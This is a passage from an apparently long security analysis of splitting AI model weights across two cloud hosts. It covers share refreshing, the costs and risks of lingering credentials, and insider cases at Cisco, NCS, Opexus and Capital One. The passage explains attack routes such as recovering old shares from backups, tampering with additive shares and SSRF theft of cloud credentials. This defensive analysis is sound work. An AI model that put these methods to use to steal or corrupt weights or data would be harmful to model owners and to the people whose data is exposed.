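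### Refreshing the shares

The defence is to replace the shares before the mover can use the old one. Sharma and Srivastava trace this method, called proactive secret sharing, to work by Herzberg and colleagues in 1995. To refresh a secret split between two hosts, the hosts agree on a fresh random number r between 0 and q − 1. Host 1 adds it and host 2 subtracts it:

a′ = a + r mod q

b′ = b − r mod q

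The r cancels out, so a′ + b′ still equals s. In effect, the hosts have split zero into r and −r and added one piece to each share. They can do this without anyone putting the secret back together.

In the running example, q is 101, and the shares 17 and 25 add up to 42. If r is 60, host 1's new share is 17 + 60 = 77, and host 2's is 25 − 60 = −35, which is 66 modulo 101. The new shares add up to 143, which is 42 modulo 101, so the hosts still hold the same weight.

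The engineer who kept the old 17 and now reads the new 66 gets

17 + 66 = 83.

This is the weight minus r. Someone who doesn't know r learns no more about the weight from it than from a single share. Moving in the other direction fails too, because an old share of 25 from host 2 and a new share of 77 from host 1 add up to 1.

The same arithmetic can break the service. If host 1 is still using its old share when host 2 switches to the new one, the model computes with 83 instead of 42. PIVOT, which Sharma and Srivastava designed for secret keys, prevents this by tying each request to one epoch, so servers can't combine shares from two epochs in one answer. Two hosts that run a split model would need something similar for its weights.

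A refresh can also move the secret to new hosts. PIVOT lets an old group of servers divide their shares among a new group without changing the key. A model owner who finds that hosts 1 and 2 hire heavily from each other could use such a procedure to replace one of them. Copies of the old shares left at the replaced host would not combine with the new shares.

### When a refresh fails

Refreshing the shares does not stop a person who reads both in the same epoch. The epoch should therefore be shorter than the quickest realistic move, measured from the last login at host 1 to the first useful login at host 2. With a yearly refresh, many moves would fit within one epoch. With a weekly refresh, a person would have to leave host 1, start at host 2 and get access to the right machines there within days.

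Backups can undo even a weekly refresh. Suppose host 2 deletes 25 from its live servers but leaves it in a backup from March. A mover who arrives in September with the old 17 needs only the backup, not the current share. Hemenway Falk and colleagues explicitly assume secure deletion in their model, because otherwise an attacker who corrupts a party today also learns its earlier shares.

Deleting data everywhere in a large storage system is hard. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), which concerns the stored memories of AI agents, assumes an attacker who eventually obtains every backup, log and leftover disk fragment ever written. Against such an attacker, deleting a record achieves nothing if the key that decrypts it survives. Encrypting the data and later destroying the key is safer. A host could encrypt each epoch's share with a new key and destroy that key at the next refresh, which would make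 every backup of the old share unreadable at once. This works only if nobody has backed up or copied the key, but a key is much easier to track than terabytes of data.

A thief can also defeat a refresh by copying r. Someone who has the old 17, the new 66 and the 60 can add them to get 143, which is 42 again. After several refreshes they need every value of r in between:

s = a + b⁽ⁿ⁾ + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ mod q,

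where b⁽ⁿ⁾ is host 2's share after n refreshes. If they miss even one of the values, the sum is useless. A mover who left host 1 six months ago would need about 26 values after weekly refreshes. That is a demanding task, unless one of the hosts has kept them all in a log.

With two hosts, each can always compute r by subtracting its old share from its new one. The values also travel between the hosts, so the security of the connection matters. Hemenway Falk and colleagues warn that an attacker who steals a party's long-term key can decrypt later messages to that party and impersonate it. Their solution keeps a signing key inside a small hardware device, which the parties use to set up new connection keys in each epoch. An attacker can use the device while they control the machine but can't extract the key.

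The refresh itself is vulnerable because a party then holds its old share, its new share and the refresh values all at once, as *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (2026) explains for its own two-party method. Hemenway Falk and colleagues therefore count a party that an attacker corrupts during a refresh as corrupted in both the old epoch and the new one. In the two-host case, an engineer logged in at host 1 during the refresh uses up the single permitted corruption for both epochs. If that engineer or an accomplice reads host 2's share at any time in either epoch, the secret is exposed.

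Another assumption in the model is that a reboot removes the attacker. Nanos and colleagues describe a case where it might not. Some network cards contain small computers that keep their own software, and wiping and reinstalling the server leaves that software untouched. If a departing engineer had tampered with one of those cards, the host could replace every share and still have a compromised machine.

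### What refreshing costs for a large model

Cryptographers developed these methods mainly for small secrets. For example, *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) includes a refresh procedure for the keys that create digital signatures, which are only a few kilobytes. A large model's weights are about a billion times bigger.

Protocols that compute on shares often use a 64-bit ring, meaning whole numbers that wrap around at 2⁶⁴. In that case q = 2⁶⁴ and each share of a weight takes up 8 bytes, so a model with a trillion weights needs 8 terabytes (TB) at each host. The same weights take up 2 TB in an ordinary 16-bit format, so the two shares together are eight times the size of the original.

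Each weight needs its own r. If host 1 generates the values and sends them all to host 2, each refresh transfers 8 TB, which takes about 1.8 hours at 10 gigabits per second or about 11 minutes at 100. Both hosts also have to rewrite their shares and, unless they switch over piece by piece, store the old and new versions at the same time. This seems practical once a week for a model worth splitting, since the protocols already send a lot of data between the hosts whenever the model runs.

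The hosts could avoid most of the transfer by agreeing on a random seed of perhaps 32 bytes, from which each generates the same trillion values. But a thief could then undo that refresh with the seed alone, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper.

If the hosts prepare random values in advance to speed up their computations, they also have to refresh that stockpile. Baron and colleagues point out that a mobile adversary can otherwise discover it. Hosts that follow a strict refresh schedule therefore can't save work by preparing months of values at once.

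The size of the shares gives the owner some protection. A thief has to copy 8 TB out of host 1, and the share can't be compressed because it looks like random noise. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy would take almost 18 hours, more than twice as long as a default CoreWeave login lasts. A thief who took only part of the share would recover only the matching part of the model. This protection disappears if host 1 saves space by storing a short seed and generating its share from it, which one of the two hosts can do until the first refresh.

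### A rough estimate

How often would one person get access to both shares through an ordinary change of job? No host publishes the numbers needed to answer this, so every input below is invented. Suppose that:

- at each host, 50 people can get access to the share in a given year;
- 10% of them leave each year;
- 15% of those who leave join the other host;
- 10% of those who join get equivalent access there, meaning access to the same customer's other share.

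At each host, 5 people leave per year and 0.75 of them join the other one. Of these, 0.075 get access again. Counting moves in both directions, that makes

2 × 50 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.15 people a year,

or 0.6 people over four years. If the moves are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.6) ≈ 45%.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If only 5 people at each host can get access, which might be more realistic for a well-run system with confidential computing, the chance over four years falls to about 6%. If half of those who join the other host get equivalent access, as might happen at a small neocloud where a few engineers look after everything, the chance rises to 95%. The estimate also assumes that people move one at a time, but a manager may bring several members of an old team. For the same average number of people moving, such moves would be rarer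 but involve more people at once.

The 45% is the chance that somebody who once had access to one host's share later gains access to the other's, whichever way they moved. None of these figures is a chance of theft, because such a person can do nothing with the second share unless they copied the first before leaving, and nearly all of them won't have. If one in a hundred had (another invented number), the expected number of people holding both shares over four years would be 0.006, or a chance of roughly 1 in 170.

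That last figure may understate the risk, because it is based on the assumption that copying the share and choosing the next employer are unrelated. A thief who has taken share *a* on purpose has a reason to apply to host 2, if they know that it holds the other share, and then to volunteer for the right team. For a very valuable model, somebody else might pay them to do it. The percentages for ordinary careers are little help in estimating the risk from such a person.

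A weekly refresh would stop most such thieves as well, since they could hardly get hired and gain access at host 2 within a week of copying the share. It would not stop someone whose old login at host 1 still works, because that login would give them the current share.

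## Credentials that still work after someone leaves

A lingering credential is any login, key, token or session that still works after its holder should have lost access. If an engineer moves from host 1 to host 2 but can still log in at host 1, they don't need to have copied anything, and no refresh schedule will stop them.

A lingering credential differs from a stolen one because the employer gave it to the person who now misuses it. The misuse is hard to spot because the log shows a familiar account logging in with the right key. A lingering credential also differs from remembered knowledge because the employer can revoke it. Changing even a memorized password makes it useless in a minute, but an employer can't change what a former engineer knows about the weak points of its storage system. In the 2019 Capital One breach, for example, the former AWS engineer got in through a customer's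 misconfigured firewall, not an old AWS login.

### What an employer has to switch off

Most large employers give each worker one central account for email, the code repository, the cloud console and other systems. Offboarding usually starts with that account, and it only works if somebody records that the person has left. At FEMA, the US disaster-relief agency, supervisors have to schedule the account's removal themselves for the worker's last day, according to HSToday. Employers lose track of contractors more easily. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, listed 18,454 contractor staff as active in April 2023, but the contracts of about 10% of them had ended, and 13 of those people still had network access.

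Staff can also reopen a closed account. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tools that automatically disable inactive accounts. According to its inspector general's *Status of Recommendations*, the tools work except when staff have manually reopened a departed user's account to preserve its contents.

Even if the employer closes the central account on time, the person's other credentials may still work, depending on what the systems they open check. If a system checks the central directory at every request, access ends at once. If it checks only an expiry date, access ends on that date. If it keeps its own list of permitted users, the person has access until somebody removes them from it.

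An open session usually lasts until its token expires. The token is a string of characters that the service gives the browser or program after a login, to use in place of the password. Many services check only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, because checking the directory every time would be slow. Cloud tokens commonly last about an hour, but AWS lets administrators set some temporary sessions to last 12 hours.

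An AWS access key, which lets a program send commands to AWS, doesn't expire by default. It belongs to a user record in AWS that may not be linked to the employer's own directory, so closing a leaver's directory account may not disable the key. A leaver who saved the key in a settings file on a home laptop can use it until somebody deletes it in AWS.

SSH keys, which engineers use to log in to remote servers, can also keep working after an engineer leaves. The engineer keeps a private key, and the server keeps the matching public key in a file. In the ordinary setup, the server lets in anyone whose key is in the file, with no other check. The employer therefore has to remove the key from every server that has it, and the entry may not include the engineer's name. If somebody later builds a server from an old disk image that still contains the key, the key will work on that server.

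Shared accounts and service accounts (used by programs, such as a nightly backup) don't belong to one person, so they stay open when someone leaves. Changing the password means telling the rest of the team and updating every program that has the password written into it. Any program the team misses stops working, so people tend to put off the change. FedScoop reports that all of the roughly 76,000 network users at US Customs and Border Protection could use one highly privileged service account to change other accounts' passwords and permissions. Someone planning to leave could have used it to take over an idle account and keep access after leaving.

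Some keys end up in places that the employer doesn't own. Many developers use one account on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, for both work and private projects. In *Making a clean exit*, Hunt describes leaving the drug company Pfizer and not wanting anyone else to have access to his personal GitHub account through his work software. The employer has the opposite problem, because a leaver's private account may contain a copy of the company's code with a working key inside, and the company can't search or close that account.

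Accounts with outside suppliers often have separate passwords, and a team can open one without telling the IT department. Even an in-house system can fall outside central controls. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, found that the IRS couldn't use its central access system to manage the privileged accounts on a new data platform.

Employers also need to collect badges and laptops. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* describes an audit of 137,375 cardholders who left the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) between 2018 and 2021. Their cards gave access to secure areas and computer systems, and the department's plan required it to cancel each card within 18 hours. It met that deadline for 51% of the cards, missed it for 22%, and may never have cancelled the other 27%, or about 37,000 cards.

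A long list of credentials makes a mistake likely even when each step is fairly reliable. If a leaver has k separate credentials and the employer misses each with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the chance of missing each credential is 2% (an invented figure), the chance of missing at least one is about 15% for eight credentials and 45% for thirty. Real misses are probably not independent, since one unsent message to the IT department can leave every credential active. Engineers who run servers tend to have the most credentials, and they are also the most likely to be able to read a share.

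### Cisco, 2018

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from the network-equipment maker Cisco in about April 2018 and went to work for the clothing company Stitch Fix. On September 24, he got into Cisco's systems on AWS and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines supporting WebEx Teams, Cisco's meeting and messaging service. According to the Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network*, more than 16,000 accounts went down for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. Ramesh pleaded guilty in 2020 and received two years in prison and a $15,000 fine. The announcement doesn't identify the credential that still worked.

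Ramesh used his own Google Cloud account to run the code that destroyed machines on AWS. He was a former employee of Cisco, an AWS customer, and had worked for neither cloud provider. AWS would not ordinarily know who had left Cisco.

A model owner is in Cisco's position at both hosts. Its own administrators may have accounts on each cloud, and one who leaves with both logins still working can read both shares without having worked for either host. The owner's offboarding therefore matters at least as much as the hosts'. The owner could reduce this risk by having different people administer each half, which would also help with the problem Dauterman and colleagues raised of one developer running every server.

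### NCS, 2023

Kandula Nagaraju was on a 20-person team that looked after a test system at NCS, a technology services company in Singapore. NCS ended his contract for poor performance, and his last day was November 16, 2022. *Ex-employee's revenge* (2024), a court report by the broadcaster CNA carried in Borneo Bulletin, describes how he used administrator credentials to log in six times from India between January 6 and January 17, 2023. He logged in again in February, after returning to Singapore for a new job, and tried out scripts for deleting servers. On March 18 and 19, four months after his last day, he ran a script that deleted all 180 of the system's virtual servers.

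The system had no sensitive data on it, but NCS lost S$917,832 (about US$678,000). In June 2024 a court sentenced Kandula to two years and eight months in prison. Hughes reports in *Ex-employee of major South-East Asian IT firm jailed* that NCS blamed "human oversight" for the credentials still working.

Kandula logged in 13 times in March, according to a CNA report quoted in Slashdot's *Fired Employee Accessed NCS' Computer 'Test System' and Deleted Servers*, bringing the total to 20 logins over about ten weeks. The team seems to have noticed only after the servers were deleted. If Kandula had only read data, NCS might never have found out.

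### Opexus, 2025

Of the three, Opexus is most like the hosts in a split design because it stored customers' data on its own servers. The Washington, D.C., company supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. On February 18, 2025, it fired twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter after learning that they had criminal records for hacking.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account at about 4:50 p.m. It had also cut off his VPN, the encrypted connection into the company's network. He tried to get in five minutes later and failed, but Muneeb, who tried at about the same time, was still connected. At 4:56 Muneeb locked other users out of an agency's database and gave the command to delete it, and two minutes later he deleted a DHS database. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases.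 When the brothers didn't know a command they needed, they asked an AI tool.

According to a report by the security firm Mandiant, Muneeb began deleting databases slightly earlier, during the video call in which Opexus fired him. *Bloomberg*'s Jason Leopold described the report in a passage quoted in *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025). In both accounts, Opexus had closed one twin's access but left the other's open.

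Some of the theft didn't depend on that mistake. At 6:22 p.m. Muneeb began copying about 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive. They belonged to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of job discrimination. Closing his network account would not have stopped this, because the files were already on the laptop, which he still had. Six days later he drove to Texas with a government identity card.

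He had also copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords belonging to users of an EEOC website that Opexus ran. According to the indictment, he tried them on other sites and got into email accounts in hundreds of instances, as well as airline, hotel and bank accounts. This went on until December 2025, almost ten months after Opexus fired him. He was using stolen credentials rather than his own old logins, and they worked because people reuse passwords. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to linking two organisations, since passwords from one company's server opened accounts at others.

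Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib, and the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man* gave his sentencing date as September 9 and the maximum penalty as 21 years. The department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026 but doesn't specify which brother it is for.

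Opexus told reporters that the terminations "were not handled in an appropriate manner", according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. It had hired the first brother eight years after the twins' 2015 convictions, but its background checks covered only seven years. It now checks ten. The Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on OPEXUS Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards* notes that Opexus was also certified under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. A model owner who relies on a host's certificates should probably ask separately how the host handles firings.

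### What sabotage would do to a split model

All three cases were mainly attacks on a former employer. They show that old access can last for months and that some people use it, but none of these people combined one host's data with another's to reveal a split secret. In a two-host design, a single lingering credential would have given them only one share.

Credentials that still work after someone leaves are a risk to the owner of a split model, because splitting makes sabotage easier. The model stops working if either share is lost, so an angry former employee who can delete just one of them can destroy it. An owner who has kept the original weights can split them again, with some downtime.

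Quiet tampering may be more dangerous. With additive shares, someone who can write to host 1's machines can change a weight without knowing its value:

(a + δ) + b = s + δ mod q.

In the running example, the shares are 17 and 25 and the weight is 42. A former engineer who changes the 17 to 22 raises the weight to 47 without learning anything about the old or new weight. They could damage the model this way, but they couldn't easily make it behave as they chose without knowing more about it. Some protocols attach a secret checksum to each share so that the hosts can detect such changes, which adds overhead.

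### How often employers leave accounts open

Government audits are better evidence than prosecutions of how often credentials still work after someone leaves. Prosecutions can't show this because they begin with damage that somebody noticed. An inspector general, an agency's independent watchdog, typically takes a set of people who have left and compares each person's last day with the date each account was closed.

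HSToday reports that 75% of the leavers' accounts auditors examined at FEMA were still active after the last working day. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 20% of a sample at CBP were not disabled promptly. Both percentages count an account closed a day late the same as one closed a year late, but only the longer delay is likely to matter to someone who first has to get access at another host.

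An audit of the IRS shows the limits of closing the central account. The Blaze's *IRS lacks adequate controls to protect sensitive taxpayer info from unauthorized access* quotes TIGTA's finding that 279 people the agency had recorded as gone still had access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023. The IRS had removed their access to its network, which it said reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Dividing 279 by the 91,000 users of those systems doesn't give a failure rate, because most of those users hadn't left.

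Offboarding is harder when many people leave at once. About 22,000 people left the IRS between April and July 2025, and they had been assigned more than 32,000 devices and other items. MeriTalk reports that 1,308 of these items, or 4%, were still missing in November 2025, and 594 were still missing in April 2026.

These figures may overstate the problem at cloud providers. Hyperscalers have far more automation than FEMA and a stronger commercial reason to remove leavers' access promptly, and auditors may choose agencies where they expect to find problems. But nobody publishes equivalent figures for AWS, Google or CoreWeave. Many providers pay outside accountants to test how quickly they remove leavers' access, as part of a security report called SOC 2, but they normally show the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. A model owner can ask for the report and read the list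 of failed tests.

The rough estimate for two hosts, based on invented inputs, was that 0.6 people over four years would have access to one share and later to the other. If 5% of them (also an invented figure) still had a working login at the old host when they gained access at the new one, the expected number of people able to read both current shares would be 0.03, or about a 3% chance that there is such a person. Even someone who planned nothing before leaving could decide later to misuse the access, or have both passwords stolen by an outside attacker.

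For the most careful providers, 5% is probably much too high. AWS, Microsoft and CoreWeave give their staff no standing access to customers' data, so a forgotten account wouldn't give access by itself. Its holder would still have to get a request approved. A leftover credential is more dangerous at a provider like the one Nanos and colleagues found, where a single key gave administrator access to every machine in a cluster.

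### Leaked keys that nobody cancels

Scans of public code provide indirect evidence about how long keys keep working. Developers often publish working keys by accident, and security companies search for them. These companies pay for the scans and sell products that deal with the problem, so they have an interest in alarming numbers, but their method is fairly clear.

GitGuardian searches newly published code on GitHub for keys and passwords and, where a service allows it, tests whether they work. It reported finding nearly 24 million new ones in 2024. It also retested keys that had worked when it found them in 2022. About 70% still worked in early 2025, and about 64% a year later. If the two tests are comparable, only about 9% of the keys that still worked in early 2025 stopped working over the next year.

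The keys in GitGuardian's figures were publicly visible on GitHub the whole time. An employer gets even less warning about a key that a former employee keeps privately. But many of the GitHub keys belong to unmaintained hobby projects and experiments, whereas a company has a departure date to prompt it to revoke access. The figures are good evidence that neglected keys usually keep working, but they are weak evidence of how well a large cloud provider revokes its own keys.

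In November 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz found working keys or passwords on GitHub for 65% of the companies it examined from the *Forbes* list of 50 leading private AI firms. It searched old versions of code, deleted copies and the personal accounts of staff and contributors, which an employer may not check. One key reportedly gave access to about a thousand private models. Wiz couldn't reach the company or got no reply for almost half of the leaks it tried to report.

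In May 2025, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a key that gave access to unreleased and private models. GitGuardian had warned the employee on March 2, but apparently not the security team, and the key still worked on April 30. An employer that relies on departing staff to hand in their own keys has the same weakness.

### Short-lived credentials

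The best general remedy is to issue credentials that expire automatically. An engineer logs in each morning and receives an SSH certificate or cloud token that lasts a few hours, so it stops working even if the employer forgets to revoke it after the engineer leaves. This solves the problem of the old key on the home laptop, and it probably would have stopped Kandula, provided he could no longer log in to get a new credential.

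A one-hour token lifetime would have done much less at Opexus. A token issued at 4:50 p.m. would have lasted until 5:50, and Muneeb had finished by 5:52. A time limit protects better against copying a large file share, which takes longer than deleting a database. At 1 gigabit per second, a one-hour session is enough to copy 450 gigabytes, or about 6% of an 8-terabyte share. At 10 gigabits per second, it is enough to copy more than half.

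Short lifetimes also move the risk to the system that issues the credentials. A former employee who can still log in to that system can get a new token every day. Most companies also keep an emergency account that works when the issuing system is down, usually with a long-lived password that several senior engineers know.

### Automatic revocation

Many employers connect their personnel records to the central directory. When someone records that an employee has left, software closes the employee's account and sends the change to every connected service. Some services can end open sessions immediately instead of waiting for tokens to expire.

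Automation covers only connected systems and recorded people. At the IRS, the data platform wasn't connected and contractors weren't recorded. Poor coordination between departments is another weakness. Weingarten (2025) reports in *Lack of coordination in offboarding, FTC's OIG report says* that auditors found it at the Federal Trade Commission. In an earlier audit of another agency, an inspector general recommended closing accounts within one working day, whether or not the person leaving had returned their laptop.

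When an employer fires someone, it is safest to close all of their access just before the conversation starts. FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Incident Detection and Response Program* (2026) recommends that the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, update its policies to address the higher risk when it removes someone against their will. With a resignation, the employer usually learns of the departure after the employee has decided to go, and the person may keep working with full access for several weeks. Closing the account on the last day meets any audit's standard for promptness, but it does nothing about what the person copied before then.

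### Changing shared secrets at each departure

When a team shares a password or key, the employer has to replace it every time someone leaves. Doing this at NCS would have shut Kandula out in November 2022. A team of 50 that loses 10% of its members a year would need about five changes a year, plus more for people who move to other jobs in the company and no longer need access.

AWS allows each IAM user two active access keys so that a team can create a new key, switch its programs over and then delete the old one without interrupting the service. If the programs run well on the new key, nobody has an urgent reason to delete the old one, so that step is easy to forget and the old key keeps working.

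It is better to keep people from learning the shared password. Some companies use a password vault, which logs an engineer in to the shared account without revealing the password and records who used it. When the engineer leaves, the employer closes one vault account. The vault's administrators can still access everything in it, so an owner should count them among those who can read the share. An engineer with administrator rights can also create a second account or install an extra SSH key before leaving, and changing the old password does not remove either.

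Employers can look for these credentials by searching their logs for any use of a former employee's accounts after the last day. This takes little effort and works for credentials that belong to one person. For a shared account, the log may show only that an administrator logged in. The employer would then have to notice that the login came from an unusual place, and the location won't look unusual if the former employee connects through a colleague's home network, as Kandula did in February 2023.

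## The 2019 Capital One breach as a test case

Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, carried out the 2019 Capital One breach, copying data on about 100 million people from the bank's AWS storage. Court documents describe her methods in enough detail to assess how much her old job contributed to the breach.

Thompson was a systems engineer on S3, the AWS service that stores customers' files. *Clouded Judgment* (Cassidy, 2023), a magazine account of the trial, reports that she started in May 2015, quit in 2016 and then failed to find another job. She began breaking into customers' accounts more than two years after leaving, according to the appeal ruling in her case, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025). Her résumé still listed Amazon as her latest employer in 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2019). She had therefore left one cloud provider without joining another.

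### How she got in

Capital One protected its applications with a web application firewall, a program that filters out harmful requests before they reach a website. The bank ran this firewall itself, on a server rented from AWS. Krebs on Security explains the attacker's route, drawing on interviews with almost a dozen experts, one of whom knew details of the investigation.

Every server rented from AWS can request information about itself from an internal metadata service, including temporary credentials for using the customer's other AWS resources. The service is meant to respond only to the server, but Capital One had set up its firewall so that an outsider could make it relay requests. Thompson sent a request from home that reached the metadata service as if it had come from the firewall, and the credentials were sent back to her. Engineers call this attack server-side request forgery,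 or SSRF.

The customer decides what such credentials can do by giving the server a role, which is a set of permissions. Capital One had given the firewall's role permission to list the bank's storage folders and read the files in them, which a firewall has little reason to do. Thompson used the role to copy the files to her own computer. She needed both mistakes, because the firewall's relaying gave her the credentials and the broad role let her use them to copy the files.

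Thompson wrote a program that scanned millions of public internet addresses associated with AWS for the same fault, without targeting Capital One in particular. Cassidy compares this to trying 37 million doorknobs without knowing who lives behind them. She got credentials from at least 200 organisations and took data from at least 30. Permissions probably explain part of the gap, since she could copy files only where the stolen role allowed it.

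The other victims included a US state agency, a foreign telecoms group and a company that sold data protection, according to the Department of Justice's 2021 indictment. She also started new servers in some victims' accounts and used them to mine cryptocurrency. She earned about $10,000 from this, and the victims were billed for the servers.

*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), written by the FBI agent in charge of the case, gives the dates from the bank's logs. On March 12, 2019, someone using a privacy service that Thompson also used tried to reach the bank's data. On March 22, commands run under the firewall's role listed the bank's folders and copied files, including credit card applications. Commands under the same role listed the folders again on April 21, and a file on GitHub with the same timestamp contained the names of more than 700 of the folders.

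Capital One lost fewer of the most sensitive details than the number of people affected suggests. The thief got about 140,000 Social Security numbers, roughly one for every 700 people affected in the United States. Martini mentions that the bank had encrypted some fields or replaced them with stand-in values (tokenisation), which probably explains the difference. A stand-in is useless without the separate system that links it to the real number. A model owner who splits weights between two hosts hopes for similar protection from keeping the pieces apart, which seems to have worked fairly well here.

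### A tip, a note and a trial

Capital One learned of the theft because Thompson talked about it. In June 2019 she sent private messages to Kat Valentine, a security consultant she didn't know, with links to the material on GitHub. Valentine first thought they were a prank, but emailed the bank on July 17, almost four months after the main theft. The FBI arrested Thompson on July 29.

The bank's logs had recorded the commands. According to Capital One, the firewall's role never listed storage folders in normal operation, so an alarm for that one event could have exposed the intruder in March. For a model owner, the delay matters more than the size of the theft, because a thief who copied a share of the data and told nobody might have gone unnoticed for years.

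AWS had received an earlier warning, whose origin is still unclear. In May 2019, at a Seattle conference meant only for Amazon employees, a colleague handed the AWS security engineer Eric Brandwine a note on hotel stationery. It gave an internet address and mentioned security credentials. The address was Capital One's, so AWS told the bank, which found nothing it thought worth pursuing. Capital One later suggested that Thompson or an associate had tried to pass on the note, and her lawyers also suggested that she may have been behind it. Judge Robert Lasnik, who presided over the trial, called this "an unproven fact".

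If Thompson did get the note to Brandwine through someone she knew at Amazon, that would be the only sign in the case that she still had a useful connection there. The note would also have been a warning to her old employer, sent after she had copied the data.

In June 2022, after a seven-day trial, a jury convicted her of wire fraud and six counts under the main US computer crime law. It acquitted her of access device fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. Those two charges concerned the personal data, which prosecutors alleged she tried to use to make fake payment cards, so the acquittals don't cast doubt on the account of how she got in.

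Lasnik sentenced Thompson that October to time served, roughly 100 days, and five years of probation. Prosecutors, who had asked for seven years in prison, appealed. On March 17, 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the sentence by two votes to one (case 22-30179, reported at 130 F.4th 1158). Judge Forrest wrote for the majority that Lasnik had given too much weight to Thompson's personal history and too little to deterring others. Judge Sung dissented, arguing that the majority had substituted its own judgment for Lasnik's.

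CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports that in November 2025 Lasnik imposed much the same sentence again: time served and five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement, with 250 hours of community service. He also kept an order to repay $40.7 million, which Thompson will probably never manage. By comparison, Ramesh got two years in prison for the Cisco attack, which did far less damage. So individuals face a real deterrent, but the punishment is hard to predict, even when the thief has all but confessed online.

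The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 over security weaknesses in its move to the cloud. The bank also settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) approved that deal in September 2022. The customers had sued Amazon too. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) reports that the same court refused in 2020 to dismiss most of the claims. That early ruling didn't decide whether Amazon was at fault.

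### Did she still have access from her Amazon job?

After Thompson's arrest, many people guessed that she had used access left over from her job at Amazon. One commentator in Computer Weekly called the breach a "harsh reminder" that cloud providers and their customers need insider threat programmes. If the guess were right, a former hyperscaler employee would have used a credential that still worked, which is exactly the risk that the owner of a split model faces.

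The evidence is strongly against the idea that Thompson used access she had kept from her job at AWS. She used credentials that belonged to Capital One's firewall role. Rich (2019) points out in *What We Know about the Capital One Data Breach* that AWS replaces such credentials automatically, so she couldn't have kept a set from 2016 that still worked in 2019. If she had a working employee login, she also wouldn't have needed to scan millions of possible entry points.

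Capital One's staff also tested the commands in the GitHub file, which Thompson had used in the attack. The commands returned the firewall's credentials, listed the folders and copied data, which shows that the whole route worked without an Amazon employee's login. Amazon said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its underlying services. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the bank's test and the prosecutors' account don't depend on its word.

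Before the trial, Thompson's lawyers argued that the misconfigured servers had authorised her by giving her the credentials. Lasnik answered in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022) that being able to get into a computer is different from having permission. He cited an older case, *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka*, in which a company had failed to deactivate a former employee's login. He wasn't suggesting that Thompson had an old login herself, though a quick reader could take the citation that way.

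### Did she use Amazon's secrets?

Thompson may have remembered something confidential from her time at Amazon, such as an unpublished weakness. This is harder to rule out because she had worked on S3, the service she stole the data from.

Using S3 was the easy part of the attack. Once the attacker had the role, she listed folders and copied files as any customer with the same permissions could. The difficult step involved the firewall and the metadata service, which is part of EC2, the AWS product that rents out servers. Working on S3 might have taught her how it fits together with EC2, but nothing in the known route required information that AWS had not made public.

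Amazon's spokesman said that the breach didn't require insider knowledge, according to American Banker's *Capital One systems breached by Seattle woman, U.S. says*. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren gave better evidence for this than Amazon did when they asked the FTC in October 2019 to investigate the company for failing to block SSRF. According to CIO Dive, their letter cited a well-known public demonstration in 2014, the year before Thompson joined AWS. It also said that an outside researcher had warned Amazon in August 2018 and recommended precautions like those at Google and Microsoft.

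In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the senators wanted to show that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness. The more widely known the technique was, the worse Amazon looks and the less Thompson needed inside knowledge. Amazon and the senators disagreed about blame, but both accounts imply that an outsider could have carried out the breach.

Amazon disputed how much SSRF mattered. Stephen Schmidt, then the head of security at AWS, wrote to Wyden that it "was not the primary factor", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. He blamed the firewall's configuration and permissions that were probably broader than the bank intended. In The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, a spokesperson said the thief could have used other methods instead of SSRF, given the access she already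 had. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, in which the relayed request produced the credentials.

AWS changed the metadata service less than a month after the senators' letter. The version it released in November 2019 requires a program to first obtain a session token, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls seldom pass on. This would probably have stopped Thompson's scanner. However, AWS kept the old version available, so customers who didn't switch it off gained little from the new one.

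### Or did she know what any expert would know?

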